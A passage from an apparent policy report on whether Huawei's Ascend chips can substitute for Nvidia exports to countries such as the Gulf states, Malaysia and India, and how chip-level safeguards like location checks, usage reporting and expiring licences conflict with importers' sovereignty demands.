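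In 2025 Huawei announced a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 chips, but its product page now lists a maximum of 1,024. Epoch AI explains that a system of 8,192 chips cannot give every pair a full-speed connection. Data sent to a distant chip passes through several layers of shared links, so the speed depends on where the chips are and how well the software arranges the work. Huawei has not published measurements of how much speed is lost.

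Huawei claims that its new network raises utilisation in clusters of 100,000 chips from 20 to 35 percent, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), a report from the company's annual conference. By that figure, 100,000 chips on the older network did the work of 20,000 fully used ones. The improvement would be large if customers saw it on their own models.

Connecting more chips also takes more electricity. Huawei lists about 100 kilowatts for a cabinet of 64 950DTs, which performs 58,800 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A Blackwell rack is usually rated at around 120 kilowatts and performs about 324,000 trillion.

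Huawei: 58,800 ÷ 100 ≈ 590 trillion operations a second per kilowatt

Nvidia: 324,000 ÷ 120 = 2,700 trillion operations a second per kilowatt

Per kilowatt, Nvidia's rack does between four and five times as much arithmetic and has a little under twice the memory bandwidth.

The electricity bill may not deter a buyer. Running Huawei's cabinet for a year takes 876,000 kilowatt-hours. An executive at the American chip company Groq told Asia Times in 2025 that power in Saudi Arabia cost three US cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the annual bill would be about $26,000, compared with about $2.4 million for the 64 chips at the price Reuters reports.

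The size of the grid connection is a bigger obstacle. Ignoring cooling, a 100-megawatt site could power 64,000 950DTs or 60,000 Blackwell chips, but on 8-bit arithmetic the 950DTs would match only about 13,000 Blackwell chips. A country short of power would therefore get much less computing from the same site if it used 950DTs.

### Why running a model is easier than training one

AI engineers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each calculation to a kernel, a small program tuned for the chip. Nvidia supplies kernels, and the tools for writing new ones, through its CUDA platform, which most AI researchers learned to work with first. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, first appeared in 2018 and is much less mature.

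Good software can improve performance as much as a new generation of chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. A buyer whose software is poorly suited to Ascend chips could therefore get much less from them than their specifications suggest.

A trained model repeats the same limited set of calculations. Once somebody has written good Ascend kernels for a popular model, others can reuse them. Each copy of the model needs only a few chips, and if a copy fails, the operator can send its users to another.

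Training makes heavier demands on the software. The chips also have to calculate how to adjust every weight, which takes additional kernels, and researchers keep changing the model's design. Thousands of chips may have to stay synchronized for weeks. One failed chip can halt the run, and a small numerical error can spread through the model and ruin it. Engineers then have to find out whether the fault is in their own code, CANN or the hardware.

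According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A data centre company in Malaysia is unlikely to get more help than DeepSeek did. Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend, but no outside buyer has the same access to the chip's designers. The Straits Times reported that, as of September 2026, leading Chinese laboratories still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and used more domestic chips to run them.

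The software gap is narrowing for some users. Huawei opened CANN to outside developers in August 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). Unlike earlier Ascend chips, the 950 supports CUDA's style of programming. DeepSeek has since released tools that let developers use one Python interface for both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, argues that the leading laboratories care less about CUDA than they did two years ago. It has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's investment in Ascend tools gives the claim some support.

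Few developers know Huawei's software. Huawei counts 5,270 monthly active developers and says that 61 percent of them, about 3,200 people, work outside the company. Nvidia reports millions of CUDA developers, although it counts them differently. A buyer outside China would probably need help from Huawei's engineers for some time, which would also make it dependent on a foreign supplier.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

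Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of two. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written in mid-2025, cited reports that SMIC would make about 300,000 of the older 910B chips and 100,000 of the 910C that year. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips. The earlier figure was a forecast for SMIC alone, and Huawei also had a stock of dies from TSMC.

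Forecasts for 2026 are harder to compare because some count chips and others count dies. Gao (2025, *Huawei doubles AI chip output*) reported that Huawei planned to raise Ascend production to as many as 1.6 million dies, including about 600,000 finished 910C chips. A 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 of them. The plan also counted dies Huawei already had in stock, according to IEEE ComSoc. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, in line with a Wall Street Journal report. The 950 also has two dies, so 1.5 million chips would take about 3 million dies, nearly twice as many as in the earlier plan.

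Epoch AI's estimate is more recent and more detailed, but it rests on uncertain assumptions about memory. It breaks down as follows:

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

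This output equals about 880,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year, about 25 times as much.

Chip fabrication limits Huawei less than memory does, at least for now. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Part of that capacity would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies. But SMIC lacks the newest lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. More wafers would therefore give Huawei more chips without making each chip much faster.

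High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron lead the market. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already built up a stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's annual output would reach the equivalent of about one million H100s by 2028.

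CXMT could do better than that, since TrendForce cites reports that it has begun making HBM3E, a more advanced type of memory, on a small scale and plans a large expansion in 2027. Memory also explains why Huawei announced the 950DT with 144 GB but lists 96 GB per chip on its SuperPoD product page.

### What is left for export?

Chinese customers already want more AI chips than Huawei can make. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate of that chip's 2026 output. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba rushed to order the 950 after DeepSeek released its V4 model in April (Capacity, *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips*, 2026). The 910C had sold out in China by late August (Liang, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026). American supply has done little to relieve the shortage. Nvidia's sales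 of the H200, an older chip that Washington lets it ship to some Chinese customers, made up less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the quarter to July.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun (also known as Eric Xu), said in the autumn that the supply of Ascend chips fell far short of domestic demand. He said Huawei supplies a limited number of foreign customers but had no plans for a full expansion abroad, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in The Register. His remarks are fairly good evidence of a shortage, because a supplier trying to win business abroad has no obvious reason to exaggerate one.

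Nobody has published a reliable figure for Ascend exports, but Huawei's output can be compared with the size of some foreign projects. According to Just Security, media reports said that the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. Saudi Arabia's Humain planned to start with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Matching one Blackwell chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic takes about four and a half of Huawei's 950DTs, each of which accounts for about 1.6 kilowatts of its cabinet's power.

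| Project | Blackwell chips | 950DTs for the same arithmetic | Share of Huawei's estimated 2026 output | Power for the 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small government cluster | 100 | 450 | 0.03% | 0.7 MW |
| Medium-sized data centre | 1,000 | 4,500 | 0.3% | 7 MW |
| Humain's first order | 18,000 | 81,000 | 5% | 130 MW |
| G42's yearly share | 100,000 | 450,000 | 30% | 700 MW |
| UAE's yearly total | 500,000 | 2.25 million | 150% | 3,500 MW |

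Judged by memory bandwidth alone, two Huawei 950DTs can replace one Blackwell chip. The UAE would still need a million 950DTs, or two-thirds of all the AI chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

Huawei could supply a small order, such as 4,500 chips, with little effect on its Chinese customers. The first deployment announced outside China, in Malaysia in May 2025, involved only 3,000. The Chinese government may also value a foreign customer more than the sale is worth to Huawei. The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology, and the company has explored markets including Malaysia and Egypt. A politically important government could therefore get chips while ordinary companies wait. An order for 80,000 would be harder to prioritise, because a Chinese company such as DeepSeek would have to go without.

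### The American warning

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. Its press release first said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Within days BIS replaced that sentence with a milder warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, but it kept the guidance and the legal argument behind it.

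The argument depends on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in an item when they know that somebody has broken, or is about to break, US export rules in connection with it. BIS presumes that the foreign direct product rule covers Huawei's chips. If so, making them for Huawei or shipping them to it required a licence, which BIS presumes nobody obtained. Anyone who knows this and later buys, sells, finances, services or uses the chips also commits a violation. By publishing the guidance, BIS made it harder for buyers to claim ignorance.

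Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that the presumption applies to people of any nationality, in any country. A company can try to rebut it, but would find that difficult because it would need to know how Huawei's suppliers made the chip, and Huawei has little reason to reveal that.

The argument is strongest for the 910C. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies inside it, and Huawei had obtained such dies through another company despite US restrictions. For chips made by SMIC, BIS relies on SMIC's use of American equipment. The guidance doesn't name the 950, but BIS called its list illustrative and extended the presumption to Chinese chips above the export-control performance threshold of 4,800 TPP. The 950DT reaches about 8,300 TPP.

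BIS does not appear to have publicly penalised any foreign company simply for using Huawei's Ascend chips, though Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 large systems to over 370 customers. Most of those customers are probably in China, where American officials have few ways to investigate and many companies already cannot buy Nvidia's best chips. A Gulf or Malaysian company that wants more American chips has much more to lose. BIS could punish it by delaying a licence, and outsiders might never hear about it. BIS can also put a company on the Entity List for acting against US interests, even if the company has broken no law.

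The warning can affect a project even without enforcement. The prohibition covers financing and servicing, so a bank or engineering firm with American business may refuse to take part. A buyer that complies with the warning may also get into trouble with Beijing, because China's commerce ministry said in May 2025 that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law.

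The legal risk might be a minor drawback for a buyer that uses only Chinese technology, but it could outweigh any benefit for one that mainly uses Nvidia chips and wants to add a few Ascend systems.

### What else could a buyer do?

China's other chipmakers include Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and the Baidu-backed Kunlun. Kunlun designs its chips to work with CUDA software, which should make moving from Nvidia easier. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes Chinese chipmakers' growing share of their home market. But these other chipmakers need the same scarce memory as Huawei, and Reuters reports that Cambricon has raised its prices too. Their faster chips are also subject to BIS's presumption. They make China's supply more varied but add little to what it can export.

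American rivals to Nvidia help buyers negotiate a lower price. AMD sells comparable accelerators, and Google mostly rents out its own, the TPU, through its cloud. In May 2025, Humain named Groq as its supplier of chips for running models. But US export controls apply to all these companies, so a buyer that switches from Nvidia to AMD still needs Washington's permission wherever it would have needed it for Nvidia's chips.

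The South Korean start-ups Rebellions and FuriosaAI design chips for running models, and Samsung or TSMC makes them. The foreign direct product rule can also apply to these chips if they are fast enough to need a licence. Both companies are still small suppliers and must compete with Nvidia for advanced memory. They might suit a government that wants a non-American vendor for one service.

A buyer can also rent Chinese chips. Huawei planned to open an Ascend 950 cloud service to global markets on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Each cluster has 1,024 chips and does about as much 8-bit arithmetic as three Blackwell racks. Renting is a good way for customers to test whether their software will work on the chips, because they don't have to pay for a data centre and can stop renting if the system disappoints.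 It is less clear whether a foreign customer that rents the chips "uses" them in BIS's sense. A government that wants control over its data may also object to a Chinese cloud provider for the same reasons as an American one.

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of models that anyone can download and run on Nvidia chips. These models protect a country if an American AI company or the US government cuts off access to a model. They do not protect it from conditions on the chips, although a buyer with an efficient model may need fewer of them. Smuggled Nvidia chips are another source of supply, but they go mostly to customers in China and, according to The Straits Times, in modest quantities. A government building a large public data centre could not rely on them.

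Finally, the buyer could wait. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Huawei chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which appeared in 2024. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Epoch AI stresses that this would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to ship in 2028, but an importer cares about the number of chips it can get. If a tenth of Huawei's output went abroad, it would equal 1.2 to 1.8 million H100s, slightly more computing power than the 500,000 Blackwell chips a year promised to the UAE. Waiting until 2030 would be expensive for a company that hopes to sell AI services now, but less so for a government that can do without its own data centre for a few years.

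### Which projects could use Ascend?

The most plausible project is a government or company running a published model for its own users, which requires no training. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB as 8-bit numbers. Huawei sells a server with eight 950DTs and 768 GB of high-bandwidth memory, so one server can hold the model and leave nearly 100 GB for users' conversations. A ministry could serve more people by adding servers. It would need hundreds or perhaps a few thousand chips, and DeepSeek has already done much of the software work.

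Adapting such a model to a local language is harder but probably manageable. The engineers would train an existing model for days on a small cluster instead of building one from scratch over months, so they would lose less if it failed. They would probably still need Huawei's help. Training a large new model on Ascend would be very risky for any importer, given what happened to DeepSeek.

A cloud company that rents chips to international customers would have trouble renting out Ascend chips, even if it could get plenty of them. Its customers already have software written for CUDA, and most would rather rent from another company than rewrite it. The company might instead use Ascend chips to sell access to a ready-made model, so that customers never deal with the chip.

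Huawei cannot replace American suppliers in 2026 or 2027 for data centres on the scale planned in the Gulf. A large Gulf buyer could move some government services to Huawei's Ascend chips, but it would still need American chips for most of its capacity, and US officials can work that out from the same production estimates. A small government with a modest chatbot project can threaten to switch far more credibly, though Washington and Nvidia also have less to lose if it does.

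## Which safeguards conflict with what importers call sovereignty?

A government that wants control over its own AI could accept some chip-level safeguards without giving up much. A location check shows a foreign agency roughly where the chips are, which is already public for many commercial data centres. An off-switch or an expiring licence would let another country shut down the data centre, and the designs meant to reassure buyers offer much less protection against that.

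AI sovereignty broadly means that a state controls the computing, data and models it depends on, but ministers use the term for several different demands. They may want protection against being cut off, so that a hospital system running on imported chips keeps working after a dispute with the supplier's government. They may want legal control of data, so that only their own courts can order someone to hand over tax records. Many want a domestic firm to operate the data centre, which keeps profits and decisions in the country. Some want to choose their own customers and partners, including Chinese ones. Most also want local engineers who can build models and repair machines without the vendor's help.

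A country can get one part of what importers call sovereignty without the others. A Malaysian company that runs a data center on Nvidia chips is a domestic operator, but it still depends on an American supplier for updates and replacements. A ministry that rents from an American cloud company can insist that its data stay in the country, but the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order the company to produce data it holds abroad.

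### What five governments stress

The Gulf states consider it important to have their own operators, such as G42 in the UAE and the state-owned Humain in Saudi Arabia. Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 sets a target of running all government operations on a sovereign cloud. Microsoft is building that cloud with Core42, a G42 company, so Abu Dhabi's officials evidently think a cloud can be sovereign while using an American company's technology.

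In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's telecoms regulator published a draft law that would let foreign governments keep data in Saudi data centres under their own laws. Saudi officials apparently hope to sell this service to other countries, and an American monitoring requirement could make that harder if those customers objected to it.

India stresses domestic capacity. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, and the government presented it as a way to secure India's technological sovereignty. The programme funds shared computing power, Indian datasets, Indian models and training. In his Independence Day speech in August 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called on Indians to build their own operating systems and AI.

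Malaysia's 2026 budget set aside 2 billion ringgit (nearly $500 million) for a sovereign AI cloud, and its ministers often say that the country will not choose between the United States and China. Indonesia has a similar tradition, which it calls a "free and active" foreign policy. A 2019 regulation, which predates the current AI boom, requires Indonesian public bodies to keep and process their data inside the country unless the technology isn't available there.

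Nvidia, aware of the demand for local operators, lists Indonesia's Indosat, India's Yotta and Malaysia's YTL among its regional cloud partners and advertises that such clouds can support "sovereign controls". These companies can keep data under local law, but they buy the same Nvidia chips as other cloud operators.

Most of these official documents focus on data, skills and investment, and some predate the debate about safeguards inside chips. They can roughly indicate what a government might object to, but they are weak evidence of what it would refuse.

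### Checking where a chip is

In the usual form of location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. For a reply that takes 2 milliseconds, the limit is

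(2 ÷ 2) × 200 = 200 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. An operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close, but a slow one may only mean the network is busy.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not a data centre in Johor Bahru from one across the strait in Singapore. A location check also can't show who is using a chip, so it wouldn't catch a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia. Voltgrid News adds that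 a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location.

A location check shows the exporter roughly where each chip is and when it last responded. A commercial operator loses little by this, but a defence ministry may not want a foreign government to know where its computers are. The check cannot stop the chip from working, although the owner may not receive the next shipment if a chip fails it.

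### Checking what a chip is running

Tamper evidence shows whether somebody has altered a chip. It can be a physical seal or a check on the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. Nvidia offers the firmware check, which it calls attestation. As Nvidia describes it, the chip measures its own state and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. Nvidia's servers then compare the measurements with the expected values and return a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on older Hopper chips such as the H100.

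Many buyers would want this check anyway, since a hacker might also alter the firmware. But Nvidia decides what counts as a correct configuration. Firmware written by local engineers would fail even if it were safer, so the check limits what they can learn to do with the machine.

Attestation is part of Fleet Intelligence, a larger Nvidia tool that also reports usage. The operator installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends readings of power, temperature, utilisation and errors to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia has published the source code and says the program is read-only, so it cannot change how the servers are set up.

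These readings can be revealing even though they don't include users' questions or a model's weights. Thousands of linked chips that run at full load for weeks are probably training a model. A sudden burst of activity in an intelligence agency's data centre might interest a foreign government even if it didn't know what the agency was computing. Data protection laws mostly concern personal data and may not cover these readings, so a government could comply with its own law and still feel exposed.

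A stricter system could report on training. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training, so that an inspector could later check a developer's account of what it had trained. The exporter would then learn about the operator's customers as well as its machines. Of the safeguards that only collect information, this one would conflict most with legal control of data and the freedom to choose customers.

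### Limiting or stopping a chip

A networking limit lets chips exchange data at full speed only within a small group. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, described this limit in 2024 as a "fixed set". A small group of chips can run a large model, but training one would take far too long. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model on 2,048 chips took about 2.8 million chip-hours.

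With 2,048 chips: 2,800,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,370 hours, or 57 days

With 64 chips: 2,800,000 ÷ 64 = 43,750 hours, or 5 years

The manufacturer could set the limit at the factory and never contact the chip again, so the exporter would learn nothing about the owner. The limit might not matter to a ministry that only wants a chatbot, but India wants its own companies to train models, and the limit would block that, one of its main purposes in buying the chips. Replacing a failed chip would probably also require the manufacturer to admit the new one to the group.

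Kulp and colleagues also discuss licences that expire. The chip has an allowance of time or computing work, and the owner must load a signed renewal before the allowance runs out. The chip needs no internet connection, because an engineer could bring the renewal on a memory stick. The exporter does not need to watch the owner, but can stop the chip by not issuing a renewal.

Suppose that a licence lasts 90 days and the owner wants to use the chip for five years. It will need about 20 renewals. If each one has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, through a dispute or a clerical error, then the chance of at least one failure is

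1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Shorter licences let the exporter act sooner against a smuggled chip, but they also make honest owners worry about renewal more often. The exporter could allow a grace period after a missed renewal, which would protect owners from clerical errors but not from a deliberate refusal to renew.

With remote disablement, the chip runs until it receives a signed command to stop or slow down. An owner who expected such a command could disconnect the data centre from the internet, so a dependable off-switch would probably have to stop the chip when it lost contact with the exporter, which would make it much like an expiring licence. With either design, someone who stole the signing key might be able to stop the chips used by hospitals, banks and ministries in several countries at once.

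The table gives a rough judgement of how much each safeguard conflicts with each demand.

| Safeguard | Protection against cut-off | Legal control of data | Domestic operator | Choice of customers and partners | Local skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Little | Some | Little | Little | Little |
| Tamper evidence | Little | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Usage reporting | Little | Strong | Some | Strong | Little |
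| Networking limits | Little | Little | Some | Some | Strong |
| Expiring licences | Strong | Little | Strong | Strong | Little |
| Remote disablement | Strong | Little | Strong | Strong | Little |

Expiring licences and off-switches conflict with having a domestic operator because the local firm would run the data centre only as long as the exporter agreed. They also limit the choice of customers, since the exporter could disable the chips if it disliked a customer.

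### The H20 dispute

China objected to chip-level safeguards before any American law required them. In July 2025 the US government said it would again allow sales to China of the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had slowed down to meet US export limits. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted location tracking in advanced chips and American experts who had reportedly said that tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

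Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a longer reply that hackers could exploit any backdoor, whatever its original purpose. Nvidia repeated in December 2025 that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. China also had a commercial reason to raise the matter, because it wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and officials discouraged H20 purchases in the following weeks. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of whether the H20 was safe or how a friendlier government would react. But it does show that a bill in Congress can damage trust in a chip before it becomes law.

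### Does the Chip Security Act require a kill switch?

The bill that worried the Chinese regulator was probably the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

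In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the package, so the details could still change.

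The fullest recent text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) filed in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies ship to or transfer within foreign countries. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. It could be a location check or a regular inspection of the data centre, and Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it might require location checks in Malaysia but only inspections in a country it trusts more.

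The text also has an option that favours American operators. A company headquartered in the United States could periodically certify that it still had all its chips, provided it kept continuous control of their operation, repair and disposal. Commerce could accept certifications from other companies, such as a Malaysian cloud company, only if it judged them reliable. A government that wants a domestic operator might mind this difference more than the location check itself.

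The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, maintains that it forbids backdoors and kill switches. Huizenga's June amendment is weaker than that, stating only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip outside a permitted area. A worried importer would want a prohibition, but the amendment does not stop Commerce from using other legal powers to require these features.

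Importers might also worry about stricter requirements later. Commerce would have to study stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment and could then require them within another two. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027 and a stricter one could follow as late as 2030. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these deadlines are far too slow, noting that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. She also objects that inspections need only be "periodic", which might give smugglers time to move chips back before inspectors arrive. Changes that would satisfy her, such as surprise inspections, would make the law more intrusive for honest buyers.

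Two clauses in Huizenga's amendment respond to foreign concerns. Commerce would have to explain how the rules apply in countries with data localisation or privacy laws, and be flexible where those laws require it. It could also waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness. To do so, it would have to find, among other things, that enough foreign chips are available without such safeguards and that other export control powers haven't solved the problem. Commerce would struggle to show that enough foreign chips are available in 2027, given how few accelerators Huawei can spare for export.

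Supporters say importers could get more chips in return. The original bill, which the Office of Representative Bill Huizenga published as the *Chip Security Act* (2025), raised the prospect of "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* similarly argues that officials can approve more exports if they can detect smuggling. The argument is sensible, but the June text only calls for Commerce to recommend any changes that would make export controls more flexible, so importers would be accepting the check now for a benefit they might never receive.

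In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account. Its decision on 30 November to make a location tool compulsory for some customers suggests that Foster was right about the basic technology.

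### From optional software to a condition of sale

In December 2025, Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence as an optional service. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from server readings and signal delays.

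The tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators, a fifth of what the UAE alone may buy in a year. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia announced the requirement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about export controls, so pressure from Congress probably explains the timing better than demand from customers.

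A monitoring tool went from optional to compulsory in less than a year, without a new law. That is a discouraging precedent for a government deciding whether to trust a voluntary safeguard. The tool is still read-only, so it has not exposed buyers to being cut off the way an off-switch would.

Only a few customers have responded publicly. Lambda, an American cloud company, praised Fleet Intelligence as a way to find faulty chips, but it had volunteered to test the tool early. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells servers through a hub in Malaysia, would install the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, said he was more concerned about delays for honest customers and about US rules "vilifying an entire region" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He makes money when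 sales go through, so his willingness is good evidence of how resellers see the tool but poor evidence of the Malaysian government's view.

Nvidia's limits on customers seem to have provoked a sharper reaction than monitoring software. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, and quotes a complaint that the limit "will definitely hurt business". The sharper reaction fits the difference in cost, since a company can install a free monitoring program in its servers fairly cheaply, but may lose a large part of its income by turning away Chinese customers.

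The US government does not appear to have publicly asked any importing government to accept a chip-level safeguard as a licence condition, although a confidential licence might contain one. For now, the reactions of China, which the United States treats as an adversary, and of a few companies are a poor guide to how the United Arab Emirates or Indonesia would respond.

### Can a different design reassure buyers?

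Open firmware would help a buyer who fears hidden functions. The buyer's engineers could read the code, compile it themselves and confirm that the chip was running the same version. Nvidia has open-sourced the program that runs on the operator's servers, so the operator can see what information leaves the data centre. The chip's hardware is much harder to inspect, since a Blackwell accelerator has 208 billion transistors. Publishing the code for an expiring licence would not make the licence less of a threat, because the buyer objects to a function it already knows about.

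Checks that both sides can verify would address much of the objection to location tracking. The importer could host the server that times the chips' replies, and American inspectors could test the server and monitor it for tampering. Washington would receive only a pass or fail for each chip, while the detailed records stayed in the importing country. The importer could see every failure before Washington acted on it and explain any innocent cause, such as a broken network cable. This arrangement would work less well for usage reports, because Washington wants the same information that the importer wants to protect.

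Leaving out the off-switch removes the strongest objection, if the buyer believes it is absent. But the manufacturer signs firmware updates, so it could add an off-switch later. A buyer could refuse updates but would then miss security fixes. A better solution would be a chip that installs new firmware only if both the manufacturer and the buyer have signed it. The buyer could test each update before signing it and reject any that added new controls.

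Shared keys work well for updates because either side can block a change. But if switching a chip off requires both signatures, the importer will refuse in any dispute, which makes the switch useless to Washington. Requiring both signatures to renew a licence leaves the importer no safer than before, because Washington can still stop the chip by withholding its signature.

A third key might solve this. Washington, the importer and a neutral body would each hold one, and any two could act together. The importer and the neutral body could renew a licence over Washington's objection, and Washington and the neutral body could refuse to renew a proven smuggler's licence. Both governments would have to trust the third party more than they trust each other, and it is hard to name an organisation that the United States would allow to overrule it on export controls.

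Designing safeguards to reassure importers is most promising for location checks and tamper evidence. It is less promising for expiring licences, because importers object to the exporter's power to refuse renewal, and without that power the licence would no longer do what Washington wanted.

### Would a Chinese supplier offer more control?

A buyer of Huawei's Ascend chips would avoid American location checks and could serve Chinese customers without having to comply with a US licence. It would still depend on a foreign manufacturer for firmware, security fixes and replacement parts. If 5 percent of the chips in a data centre failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 81 percent would still work after four years. That decline is slow compared with the effect of an off-switch, but replacements may be hard to get because Huawei can't meet demand in China.

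Chinese law gives the buyer little protection from the Chinese state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to assist with intelligence work. Since 2021, makers of network products have also had to report security flaws to the government within two days of learning about them, possibly before foreign customers receive a fix. Huawei says it does not install backdoors and would not do so on request. Foreign buyers would find that claim about as hard to check as Nvidia's.

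China can also restrict exports for political reasons, as it did with rare earths in 2025. Huawei's more open software helps local engineers learn, but the company still designs the chips. Replacing Nvidia with Huawei would protect an importer from US restrictions but expose it to Chinese ones. Whether this counts as more sovereignty depends mainly on which government the importer expects to have disputes with.

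A buyer that used both suppliers would be harder to shut down completely if its most important services could run on either chip. It would still face the US legal warning about Ascend, and the US might demand that it remove the Chinese chips.

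## What have the Gulf states accepted?

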